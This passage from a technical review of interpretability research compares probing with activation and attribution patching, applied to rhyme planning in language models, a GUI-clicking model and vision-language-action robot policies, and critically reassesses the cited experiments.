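| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responds to a change at the line break. In the other 13 models, including the large Qwen3 and Llama-3 models where probes at the line break performed well, that change produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of second lines.

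Patching one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, differs from the other models. In its early layers, only the last word has an effect. Around layer 30, that effect drops sharply and the effect of the line break rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48 to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Steering with averaged differences between rhymes, which used much more data, gave the same result for the largest model of each family.

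### Path patching and the five heads

Copying the whole state at the line break does not show how information about the rhyme gets there. Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one attention head at a time in layers 27 to 45, and no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by the share of their attention at the line break that goes to the last word, which is about 95% or more for the top three.

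To test the highest-ranked heads together, they used path patching, which changes only what flows along a chosen route through the network:

1. Run the "fright" line with the state at its last word replaced by the one from the "fear" line. Save what each chosen head outputs at the line break.
2. Run the "fright" line again with its own last word intact, and insert the saved head outputs at the line break.
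3. Count how many second lines rhyme with "fear".

In the second run the last word still holds "fright", so the new rhyme can reach the second line only through the chosen heads. With the top five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, 57% of the second lines used the new rhyme. Copying the whole state at the best layer had given 63%, so the five heads recover about 90% of that effect. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the feed-forward layers at the line break.

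The 90% figure is a rough estimate from five pairs of lines, and its interval extends past 100%. Copying the same five heads' outputs directly from the "fear" run gave only 46%. Adding more heads to the path patch lowered the rate to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen, which would not happen if the extra heads were irrelevant. The evidence that the original five heads carry the rhyme is still good. Changing one head alone probably had no effect because the other four still brought "fright" to the line break.

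### Where the rhyme studies disagree

Researchers began looking at the line break because of an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Haiku completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit, and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. Suppressing those features made Haiku end the line with words such as "habit" much more often, and the words before the ending changed to fit. The features therefore affected the fine choice between words with the same rhyme sound.

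This seems to conflict with the results from the 13 models that do not use the line break. But Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team did not analyse the last word of the first line, so Haiku may use both that word and the line break, or it may differ from the open models.

Maar and colleagues steered 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters using averaged differences in activations between lines with two different rhyme sounds. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all of the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These results agree with Ma and Rui's on location.

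Their conclusions still sound opposed, mostly because they define planning differently. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site in one model. If steering at the last word changes the rhyme, Maar and colleagues count that as evidence that the model had planned the rhyme. But a model with no plan would give the same result if it attended to the last word when producing the rhyme, because steering there in an early layer is much like editing the word.

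Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this kind of looking back in Qwen3. They traced features through the network and found that, late in the second line, features for the approaching end of a line drew attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the rhyme sound forward. They also steered the models at the end of the first line by multiplying the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

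The main conflict is over whether models choose the words leading up to a planned word so that it fits. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it both causes the later word and shapes the words before it in this way. They found little of this shaping in Qwen3 couplets. Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, including Qwen3, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict.

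The metrics differ more. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the ending, so only the words in between could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compared the words written with and without steering, but kept steering on while the model chose the ending. Steering may produce the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words, which would hide a modest contribution from those words. When they turned steering off for the ending, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly all cases after words written without steering, but in only about 60% after words written with it. They warn that the first figure is inflated because they kept only couplets that rhymed.

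The interventions differ too. An averaged difference includes everything that separates two groups of lines, while the rule Hanna and Ameisen used to pick out rhyme features missed a fair number of them. Differences in metrics and interventions could therefore explain the disagreement about the words in between. The difference at the line break looks like a real difference between models, because two interventions produced the same result there.

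There is some evidence that steering changes the rhyme sound more easily than the specific word. On one prompt, Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which rhyme. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than they achieved for rhyme sounds. They built the steering vectors from only a handful of lines, so poor vectors may explain the smaller effect. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word in a minority of couplets, typically where the word needed a short set phrase such as "in the night".

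### A trait that is readable early and effective late

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for the same kind of gap between layers. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning a research project. The speakers had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated their credentials. Just before the model's next turn, a linear probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. By layer 40, accuracy was near chance.

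They then paired source and target dialogues on the same topic that differed in one speaker's level. At one layer, they subtracted the target's state from the source's and added the difference to the target's state. They measured the effect by a final probe's confidence in the source's level, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means a full match with the source. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the trait was most readable. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40 on, so it was nearly complete where the probe failed to read the trait. That failure need not mean the information was gone, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes of linear probes in general.

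The experiment shows less about expertise than the paper's title suggests. Adding source minus target to the target gives exactly the source state, so the patch carries over everything that differs between two separate conversations. A large effect is also nearly guaranteed when the patch is applied just before the final probe, as it would be just before a model's output. Random vectors of equal length showed no comparable rise with depth, but a more informative control would be a state from a different conversation with a partner of the same level. Okamoto and Sarti's same-level control used the same conversation as source and target, so the patch changed nothing.

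The score also measures a probe's confidence, although by then the probe can hardly read the trait. Late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the two sets of next-token probabilities differed overall by only around $10^{-8}$, so the next token must have stayed practically the same. The results do show that a state swapped in at layer 8 has little influence on the final state.

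One likely reason is that later layers collect the information from the dialogue again. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for image models that count objects. These models produce their answers from a summary token. The count is already fairly readable in that token before the final layers, but patching the token changes the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because attention is still writing into it before then.

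Similar gaps occur in different kinds of networks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe on the full state succeeded at every layer, while an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a maze solver with two internal states. Both states contain the path, but copying one transfers more of the path than copying the other.

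### A click one cell too low

The position of a mouse click is a finer choice than any of these. In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues studied UI-TARS 1.5 7B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. They showed it 1,445 images, each with one coloured square in one cell of a 17 × 17 grid on a grey background, and told it to click the square. It hit the square in 413 images (29%) and clicked exactly one cell below it in 837 (58%). These counts give a failure rate of 71%, although the abstract reports about 50%.

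The model writes a marker token before the coordinates. Around layer 14, a linear probe at this marker could read the square's true position with an average error below 10 pixels, while each cell was 28 pixels wide. Patching the marker's state had its strongest effect in layers 21 to 25, where the position probes were less accurate. Other probes in the late layers predicted with 80% balanced accuracy whether the click would land one cell low. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model represents both the right and the wrong location, and that its late layers select the wrong one.

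The true position can clearly be read from the network, but the evidence for a separate wrong location is weaker. Probes for the model's own click missed by 16 to 20 pixels on average, more than the 14 pixels from a cell's centre to its edge. A probe that read only the true position could do about as well by always predicting a click one cell lower. It would be right for the 837 clicks that landed one cell low and off by 28 pixels for the 413 hits and the 76 clicks that landed two cells low. Its average vertical error over these images would be about 10 pixels. The probe for the error itself is better evidence, unless the model misses more often in some parts of the grid, since position alone would then help predict a miss.

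The patch also does not show where in the network the click goes wrong. Neo and colleagues copied states between an image with the square at (154, 154) and one with it at (238, 238), and scored whether the first digit was "1" or "2". That digit belongs to the horizontal coordinate, but the usual error is vertical. The images would allow a better test, because the square appears in every cell in five colours. If the model hits the red square in some cell but clicks below the blue one in the same cell, a researcher could copy states between those two runs and score the vertical digits.

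### Why a probe and a patch can disagree

The line break in a couplet may hold an unused copy of the rhyme sound. In that case, attention copies the sound there from the first line's last word, and a probe can detect it, but the second line's rhyme depends only on the last word. Alternatively, the second line may be able to use either token, so that changing one leaves the original rhyme available at the other. A researcher can distinguish these cases by blocking attention from the second line to one token or both, while still letting the line break attend to the last word.

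| What the line break holds | Line break blocked | Last word blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused copy | still rhymes | stops rhyming | stops rhyming |
| One of two usable copies | still rhymes | still rhymes | stops rhyming |
| The only copy in use | stops rhyming | still rhymes | stops rhyming |

When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to these tokens in Gemma3 27B, the model still rhymed well with either token blocked, but not with both. Together with the patching results, this means that the line break is sufficient to change the rhyme in that model but not necessary for it. In the related Gemma2 9B, they found two heads that attend to both tokens while the model writes the second line. Copying just those heads' outputs from a steered run recovered 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on the next-token logits in four examples.

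This test would help most with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching at the line break almost never changed their rhymes, which makes the last row very unlikely. This result doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, because a model might normally use the last word but still be able to use the line break instead. If the models still rhymed with the last word blocked, the copy at the line break would be a working backup; otherwise, it would be unused, at least for rhyming.

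A patch can also be too narrow if the information is spread over more layers, heads or positions than the researcher changes. Ma and Rui copied all layers at the line break, which rules out a spread over layers but not over positions. The same limit applies to a test by Hanna and Ameisen, who had models continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In several models, including Llama-3 8B, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well (macro-F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7). But copying every layer's state at that token from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The model could still attend to the original story's opening at earlier positions.

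Researchers can check this by extending the patch to more positions until the output follows the other run. Copying every position would succeed trivially, so the result is informative only if a small set of positions works and other sets of the same size do not.

Later layers may also overwrite a patch, as the dialogue and counting experiments suggest. To test this, a researcher could patch the early state and block that position's attention to the rest of the input in later layers. If the patch now has an effect, the network can use the early state but normally replaces it. If the patch still has no effect, overwriting with information from the rest of the input does not explain why.

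Finally, the network may use the information in a state, but along a different direction from the one the probe found. This matters when researchers change the state only along the probe's direction. Even directions the network does not use correlate slightly with the label by chance, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour such directions. Probes trained with the penalty gave directions close to those found by directly optimising the effect of an intervention. If an intervention along an unpenalised probe's direction fails, researchers should therefore repeat it along a penalised probe's direction or a directly optimised one before concluding that the network does not use the information.

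## Changing the verb, the object or the direction in a robot's instruction

Researchers can vary one choice at a time by changing a single word in a robot's instruction. In "put the mug on the left plate", the verb specifies the kind of movement, which is a coarse choice, while "mug" and "left" specify fine ones. Tracing the effect of a change through the network requires some knowledge of how a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns words into movement.

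### How a VLA produces a movement

Many VLAs have two parts. The backbone is a vision-language model that turns the camera images and the instruction into hidden states. The action expert is a separate, usually smaller module that produces the movement. *$\pi_0$* (2024) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in which the action expert has 300 million of the 3.3 billion parameters.

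Attention connects the two parts differently in different models. In π0.5, the successor to π0, the action expert has 18 layers, one for each layer of the backbone. At every layer, its action tokens (positions that stand for upcoming motor commands) attend to each other and to the backbone's states at the same depth. In Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the action expert has 32 layers. Half are cross-attention layers, which read the backbone's output, and in the other half the action tokens attend to each other. The action tokens can attend to words only at every fourth layer (0, 4, 8 and so on).

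The expert outputs a chunk of commands for the next moments of the movement. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a usable chunk. At each step it predicts a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each number should change. Developers train it to do this by flow matching. They take a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$, mix them in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and have the network predict the velocity that leads straight from the noise to the demonstration:

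$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\right].$$

$v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $o$ is what it receives from the backbone. Suppose one command in the demonstration was 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. The correct velocity is 1.0, and the halfway value is 0.1. The network receives 0.1 but neither endpoint, so it has to infer from the images and the instruction where the number should go. When the robot runs, ten steps of 0.1 at a velocity of 1.0 take the number from −0.4 to 0.6.

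### Attribution patching and its errors

Activation patching needs a new run for every site, which is expensive in a model with dozens of layers and hundreds of tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score $M$ changes for a small change in each number of a state $a$:

$$\hat\Delta = (a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}})^\top\, \nabla_a M(a^{\text{corrupted}}).$$

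Running the model once on each input, followed by one backward pass to compute the gradients, gives estimates for all sites at once. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold when the sites are every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The formula assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the clean state. Suppose the state is a single number and the score follows the S-shaped curve $\sigma(a)$ used earlier for probes.

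| Corrupted value | Clean value | True change in score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 |

At −6 the curve is almost flat, so the estimate misses nearly the whole effect. At 0 the curve is steepest, and the estimate is three times too large. Both errors occur in language models. *AtP* (2024) found many false negatives among the keys and queries that determine attention, because attention weights follow a curve like this one. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates were on average about twice the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variation.

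Nanda found the estimate good for small changes, such as replacing the output of one head in GPT-2 small, and bad for whole residual streams. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error mostly to the layers after the patched site. With $\delta$ for the change in the state and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the score curves,

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

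They divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate and treat the estimate as suspect when the ratio exceeds about 0.3. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, and its ratio was 1.32, well above that threshold.

In the example above, the ratio is about 6 for the first row, which is also a clear warning. For the second row, the estimate is badly wrong, but the ratio is exactly 0 because the curve has no curvature at its midpoint. A low ratio therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. A safer check is to run real activation patching on some of the sites. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) does this and uses the measured errors to adjust the remaining estimates.

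### Five kinds of altered instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps at random from demonstrations of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, and altered the instructions in five ways:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup"; "put" becomes "position" |
| More general term | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel"; "pick up" becomes "elevate" |
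| Opposite direction | "the left plate" becomes "the right plate" |
| Object absent from the scene | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| No instruction | an empty string |

They then restored the original state at the output of one layer's attention module and measured the change in the model's error, the flow-matching loss. They estimated this change for all layers with attribution patching and measured it exactly for some.

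| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the largest effects | the first few, around 6, and after 12 | 0 to 10 |
| Layers that stand out for direction words | 1 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Verbs or nouns | verbs slightly stronger | nouns stronger |
| Correlation between estimated and measured effects | 0.089 | 0.946 |

GR00T N1.7 reacted more strongly overall. In that model, the effects rise just after each cross-attention layer, which is consistent with information from the backbone entering at those layers. Wulff and Cangelosi treat this link to the architecture as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

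Reversing a direction word had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models, but in GR00T N1.7 it barely changed centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar the states for different inputs are to one another before and after a change. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that it barely changed because "left" and "right" have very similar internal representations. It may also have barely changed because CKA subtracts the average state first, so a shift that is the same for every input has no effect on it, however much that shift alters the movement.

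The correlation of 0.089 means that the estimates for π0.5 are almost useless for predicting the measured effects. For direction words, the estimates were positive while the measured effects were negative. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original state reduced the error, as one would expect. But the paper also interprets negative estimates in late layers as evidence that the altered instruction may have improved the prediction, which would require the opposite convention. The sizes of the effects are therefore easier to interpret than their signs.

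### Whether the verb and noun tests are comparable

Verbs ranked only slightly above nouns in π0.5, and that ranking comes from attribution patching, which failed in that model. The opposite ranking in GR00T N1.7 has better support, because the estimates there closely follow the measured effects.

Even with exact measurements, the comparison between verbs and nouns would be uneven, because some substitutions change the meaning more than others. The word list has only four verbs, and their synonyms keep nearly the same meaning, such as "place" or "position" for "put" and "shut" for "close". Some noun synonyms change the meaning much more. "Stove" can become "boiler" or "kiln", and "drawer" can become "cabinet", which is another object on the list. Among the general terms, "stove" and "moka pot" both become "kitchen appliance", so an instruction that mentions both no longer distinguishes them.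 "Microwave" has no synonym, so it stays unchanged. A stronger reaction to nouns could therefore reflect larger changes to the nouns.

None of the verb substitutions changes the kind of action, for example from picking up a mug to pushing it. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to the wording of the coarse choice, not to the choice itself. Wulff and Cangelosi group direction words with verbs as words that alter the action, but in "the left plate" the direction word identifies which plate to use, so a large effect of "left" would be an effect on a fine choice. Direction words also occur in only some instructions, so their results come from a different mix of tasks.

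A low error score is a good sign after some changes to the instruction and a bad sign after others. If a word is replaced with a synonym, a model that understands the instruction should keep its error low. If "left" is changed to "right", the same model should move to the other plate. The demonstration still goes to the left plate, so the model's error rises, while a model that ignored the word would have a lower error. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest running the robot, or comparing its movement with one that fits the new instruction.

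Benchmarks that run the robot can score which object it chooses separately from whether it completes the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports that a robot given a reworded instruction can still choose the same object but complete the task less often. If a synonym raises the error, the cause may therefore be a less accurate movement toward the same object. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrased instructions, ranged from 51% to 82% across models.

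Researchers could also use LIBERO-Para to compare changes in action wording and object wording more fairly. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it has 870 cases that change only the wording of the action and 259 that change only that of the object. Researchers could match cases from the two sets by how far they alter the meaning. To test the coarse choice itself, they would need scenes in which the same object can be both picked up and pushed, with a demonstration of each.

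Changing the noun can also redirect a robot that has not found the object, because the robot may go to a position it remembers from training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in LIBERO scenes and kept the instruction the same. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the requested object in only 42 of 200 episodes, and it usually went to where that object had been in training. When they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object, π0.5 mostly went to where the new object had been in training.

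### Separating the object from its place

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates an object's identity from its position. The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects on a table, each in both left-right arrangements, and combined every scene with a request to pick up one object or the other. They studied π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

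Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers copy a state from one of three donor runs into this run. The table shows where the arm should go if the copied state carries the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location of the target.

| Donor run | Layout | Requested object | Target location |
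|---|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged, banana requested | right | right | left |
| Same scene, banana requested | left | right | right |
| Objects exchanged, apple requested | right | left | right |

Each kind of information predicts a different column, so a site that matches one column in all three tests probably carries the corresponding kind. For example, if the copied state means "banana", the arm should go to the banana on the right even when the donor's banana was on the left.

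The researchers reconstructed the path of the robot's hand from the predicted commands and measured how far a patch moved it toward the path the model takes when asked for the other object:

$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patched}}-\tau_{\text{original}},\; \tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}}\rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}.$$

$E$ is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way. Unlike the error in the LIBERO-10 study, this score measures change toward a specific alternative movement.

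In the early layers, image tokens carried the layout, with $E$ close to 1 for the more important camera (the outside camera in MolmoAct2 and the wrist camera in the other two models). The token for the target noun carried the requested object. Both results are unsurprising in the first layers, where copying a state is much like changing the input. But the noun's influence weakened with depth, and text tokens in deeper layers began to carry the target's location. Copying these tokens from a run with the objects swapped redirected the arm, even though both runs had the same instruction.

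This location spanned several text tokens. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, copying just four tokens had 89% of the effect of copying all the text. These were the noun, the full stop after the task, and a "The" and a "the" in the standard text that follows. From about layer 22, much of the effect came from a special token at the end of the prompt.

In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so changing the instruction leaves the image states exactly the same. In π0.5, image and text tokens attend to each other. Copying its image states from a run with the same picture but the other instruction redirected the arm, so those states contained information from the instruction.

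### The layers the action expert reads

To find where this information passes to the action expert, the researchers replaced only what the expert received from the backbone at chosen layers, leaving the backbone's own computation unchanged. They averaged the results over the two donor runs in which the target was on the other side.

| Model | Best single layer | Best three adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
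| MolmoBot | over 50% | close to 70% |
| π0.5 | over 35% | over 70% |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 30% | over 40% |

The percentages are values of $E$. The strongest layers are in the middle to late part of each backbone, around layer 24 of 36 in MolmoBot and layers 14 to 16 of 18 in π0.5. The paper calls these layers the action-conditioning interface.

When the donor run had a different target in the same place, replacing one or three layers changed the path by at most 2.2% of the full distance. This suggests that the expert receives a location. However, the expert could instead receive the layout and the requested object separately and combine them itself, because replacing both together would give the same location. To test this, the researchers copied only the image tokens, only the noun or all the text at these layers of the backbone. The path still moved by at most 5% when the target was in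 the same place, compared with 42 to 88% when it was on the other side, so the location state is a commitment.

The interface is not the only route, since replacing every layer except the strongest ones still had an appreciable effect. In MolmoAct2, the best three layers account for less than half of the full change. The researchers also note that the location state could be a plan for a particular movement rather than a set of coordinates.

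### Removing the other connections

If the action expert mainly uses a few layers, a robot should still work without the expert's connections to the other layers. The researchers tested this with versions of MolmoBot whose experts read only selected layers, running 1,000 simulated episodes of each of three tasks.

| Layers the expert reads | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released model | 46.9% |
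| 23 to 25 | full training | 46.7% |
| 24 | full training | 45.6% |
| 23 to 25 | released model, adapted | 45.1% |
| 24 | released model, adapted | 44.5% |
| 12 | released model, adapted | 17.8% |

Reading only layers 23 to 25 cut the estimated computation by 33%, partly because the backbone could stop early. It also reduced the time to produce one chunk from 311 to 209 milliseconds.

The result confirms that these layers supply enough information for the whole task. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because training could have taught the new versions to put more information in those layers. Layer 12 is also a limited control, since a backbone that stops there has done much less processing. A version that read only layer 30 would better test whether layer 24 itself matters or whether any sufficiently late layer would work.

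On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 when it read all layers. These are too few trials to show that the two versions are equally good, since the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in favour of the full model to 16 points against it. Reading fewer layers saved only about 5% of the computation, because the backbone accounts for most of it in either case.

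The patching experiments cover 13 object pairs, two positions and the first moment of each episode, when both objects are visible and the arm has not moved. They can distinguish left from right, but not two grasp points on the same apple. Every instruction is to pick something up, so the experiments cannot locate the choice between picking up and pushing. The later trials include grasping and placing, which suggests that the same layers remain useful after the first moment, but no patching experiment tested what information those layers carry at that stage.

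### When memory and vision point to different places

In the scenes with two objects, the target's location came at least partly from the images. In LIBERO, π0.5 can also use a memorized location. Zhang and colleagues separated two routes by which the instruction can reach that model's action tokens. The action tokens can use image tokens that already carry information from the instruction, or they can attend to the instruction directly.

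They blocked one route at a time in 200 episodes where the requested object had moved. They counted only reaches that a remembered place could not explain, which lowered the starting figure from 42 to 29.

| Attention blocked | Reaches to the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| From image tokens to the instruction | 0 of 200 |
| From action tokens to the instruction | 64 of 200 |

The robot needs the route through the image tokens to find the moved object in these episodes, while the direct route often pulls the arm back to the old place. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. A researcher who tested only familiar scenes would therefore have concluded that the direct route hardly matters.

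## Replacing a robot policy's internal states for a whole episode

Patching at the first moment of an episode shows where the arm starts to go, but not what the robot does next. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) instead replace a policy's internal states at every time step, a method they call activation injection. They apply it to five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (OFT below), X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. They conclude that the action expert represents workspace coordinates rather than objects, and that the backbone selects the goal.

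### Replaying one task in another scene

Suppose task A is to put the soup in the basket, and task B, in a different scene, is to put a mug on a plate. The procedure is:

1. Run task A and save the states of the chosen layers at every time step.
2. Start task B with its own scene and instruction.
3. At each time step, replace the states of those layers with the ones saved at the same step of task A, and let the remaining layers run.
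4. Carry out the resulting movement, take new camera images and repeat.
5. Compare the movement with normal runs of both tasks.

If the copied states stand for "the soup", later layers could locate the soup in the current images and send the arm there. If they stand for a place, the arm should go to where the soup was during task A, whatever is there now. The test can distinguish these possibilities only if some layers after the replacement still have access to the current images.

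The main experiment on π0.5 leaves no such layers. The researchers replaced the outputs of the action expert's last two layers, 16 and 17, at all 50 action tokens. After layer 17 the model only converts those states into velocities, so every velocity $v_k^A$ comes from task A. Let $a_A$ be the command recorded in task A, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ the random numbers from which the expert starts in each run. Ten steps of 0.1 then give

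$$a = \epsilon_B + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^A = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

Grant and colleagues confirm that with the same starting noise, the output is exactly task A's command. The replacement then simply replays task A's commands, so it would send the arm to the old position even if the policy had found the soup purely by sight during task A. The test therefore cannot distinguish an object from a place at these layers.

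The simulated runs used new starting noise. In two draws, the new noise shifted the command by 2.18 and 3.73, though the command's length was only 1.03. The simulated robot therefore received task A's commands with large random errors added.

### Override rates

To score a run, the researchers compare its command $a_t$ at step $t$ with the commands from normal runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

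The override rate is the share of comparisons that favour task A, after excluding near-ties:

$$\text{override rate} = P(\Delta_t > 0.05 \mid |\Delta_t| > 0.05).$$

The rate with ties included is $P(\Delta_t > 0)$. The researchers also calculated some rates from the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commands.

| Model | Near-ties excluded | Ties included | Measure with ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
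| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | commands |
| OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | commands |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | commands |
| X-VLA | – | 52.8% | hand velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | whole episodes, no tie rule |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | hand velocity |

Only the π0.5 result, from 1,968 episodes, stays near 100% when ties count. For X-VLA, 60% of the comparisons were near-ties. The 99.8% rate on the remaining 40% already accounts for about 40% of all comparisons, so hardly any of the near-ties can have favoured task A. GR00T N1.5 drops from 57.0% on 270 episodes to 6.7% on 180. Near-ties make up only 5.6% of the second set, so most of the drop must come from the change of measure or of episodes. Even by the first measure, GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on long tasks.

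SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one that replaced states in its action expert (78.6%) and one that replaced them in its backbone (25.6%). The expert's figure is the fairer comparison with π0.5. The intervention was also weaker on SmolVLA, where the researchers replaced only what each feed-forward layer adds and left the rest of the residual stream intact. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its expert alternates between reading the backbone and processing its own action tokens, but the weaker intervention could also explain it.

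A sixth policy, ACT, takes no language input and was meant as a control. The replacement left its commands exactly the same, so its override rate of 0% is not evidence for or against the other results.

The content of the copied states matters. When the researchers inserted random vectors of the same length into π0.5, the movement was closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. The override rate measures the general direction of movement more than the sequence, so an override does not mean that the robot repeated task A's path. When the researchers replayed the saved states in random order, 87.0% of 54 episodes still counted as overrides, compared with 100% in the original order and none without replacement. On other versions of π0.5, the figure for random order was as low as 70%.

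A comparison of whole hand paths, which allows for differences in speed, gives lower figures. The path was closer to task A's in 87.0% of 338 episodes, but in only 11 of 24 episodes of long tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the low figure for long tasks to runs that the replacement cut short.

They also mixed the saved states with the current ones instead of replacing them outright, on seven pairs of tasks with five episodes each:

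| Share of the saved state | Episodes closer to task A | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 75% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

Even a quarter of the saved state makes many attempts at task B fail without producing task A's movement. This fits a gradual shift in the commands better than a switch between two stored movements.

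### The physical arm and the moved object

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e robot arm with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They recorded two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, then replayed each recording while giving the instruction for the other task. This time they reused the recorded starting noise. The table shows how often the robot performed the recorded task.

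| Condition | Block task replayed | Toy task replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No replacement | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all eight failures with the toy, the arm first reached for the toy and went elsewhere only after failing to grasp it. The paper attributes these failures to the toy's softness.

The researchers then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and replayed the states 50 times. Every time, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air, or picked up another object if one was in the way. When they exchanged two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. This is evidence that the replayed movement is tied to coordinates, as the researchers say. But with matched noise the arm was receiving the recorded commands, which do not adjust when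 someone moves an object, so the 50 trials would have had the same result even if the policy represented the object accurately.

In the comparison runs, which used the instruction for the recorded task but replaced no internal states, the arm reached the object in its new position. The paper gives no count for these runs, but they suggest that on this arm π0.5 ordinarily uses the images to find its target.

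Experiments that leave π0.5's internal states alone provide better evidence that it relies on remembered places. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving the objects lowered π0.5's success from 92–98% to 8–38%. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw π0.5 return to old positions after they swapped two objects. In both cases the policy had the current images and still went wrong, which replaying recorded states cannot show.

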